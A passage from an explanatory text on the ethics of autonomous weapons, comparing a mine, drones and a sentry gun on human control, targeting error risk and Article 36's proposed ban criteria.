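| Recall | Only while the link holds | None without a data link | None | Operator can refuse to fire | None |
| 1. Did a person pick the target, or was there only one? | Yes, unless the program picks a substitute | Only if one radar matches | No | No, the gun finds people | No |
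| 2. Does somebody check before the strike? | Only while the link holds | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3. Will the user's grounds hold? | Usually | Often, less so in cities | Yes, if no neutral submarines come and the war goes on | Operator judges at the time | Not where civilians drive |
| 4. Does she understand the weapon? | If she knows what it does when it loses the target | Probably | Probably | If she knows it can't recognise civilians | Doubtful with a trained program |
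| 5. Does it look for people? | No | No | No | Yes | Not with these settings |
| 6. Is it within the example cap? | Yes | Not on a long search | No | Yes, it never fires by itself | Yes |

The second half of the fourth question, whether the user knows that others will hold her responsible, depends more on her army than on the weapon.

The mine and the area-search drone get the same answers to the first two questions but opposite ones to the third and sixth. The drone stays within the cap but may well destroy a farmer's lorry, while the mine exceeds the cap many times over but will probably sink only its intended targets. The area in square kilometres multiplied by the time in hours is 10 for the drone and about 85,000 for a mine that waits three weeks and can reach 168 square kilometres.

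The mine therefore has about 8,500 times as many chances to meet a wrong object, but it is still the safer weapon if objects that could be mistaken for a target are more than 8,500 times rarer in its patch of sea than on the drone's farmland. Suppose one civilian lorry enters each square kilometre of the farmland every hour, which puts ten in the drone's area during its search. The mine would meet ten wrong vessels in three weeks only if about 170 vessels that sound like the enemy's submarines passed through its circle each year. In most waters, an honest officer could be sure that fewer would pass, even if she did not know the exact number.

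The pilot of the marked-target drone chose a particular lorry 25 seconds before the strike, while the officer in the mine case never chose a particular submarine. Yet the drone may be more likely to kill the wrong people. If its program switched vehicles in one attack in 20 and half the vehicles nearby were civilian, one attack in 40 would hit civilians. A mine in water that no neutral submarine enters would hit none. Someone who cares most about avoiding mistakes would prefer the mine, and someone who thinks a person must choose each target would prefer the drone. An engineer could partly satisfy both by programming the drone to break off the attack when it loses the lorry, though more attacks would then fail.

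For the sentry gun, the second and fifth questions give conflicting results. The gun looks for people, which Article 36 wants to ban, but in approval mode an operator decides on every shot. Article 36 objects to a sensor match that triggers force, and here a match triggers only an alert. On that reading, the gun passes as long as it stays in approval mode. Supporters of a ban can still object that an army under attack could change the mode within minutes if its operators had more alerts than they could handle. Building the gun without software for firing by itself would meet most of that objection, but DODAAM's customers would lose the other two modes.
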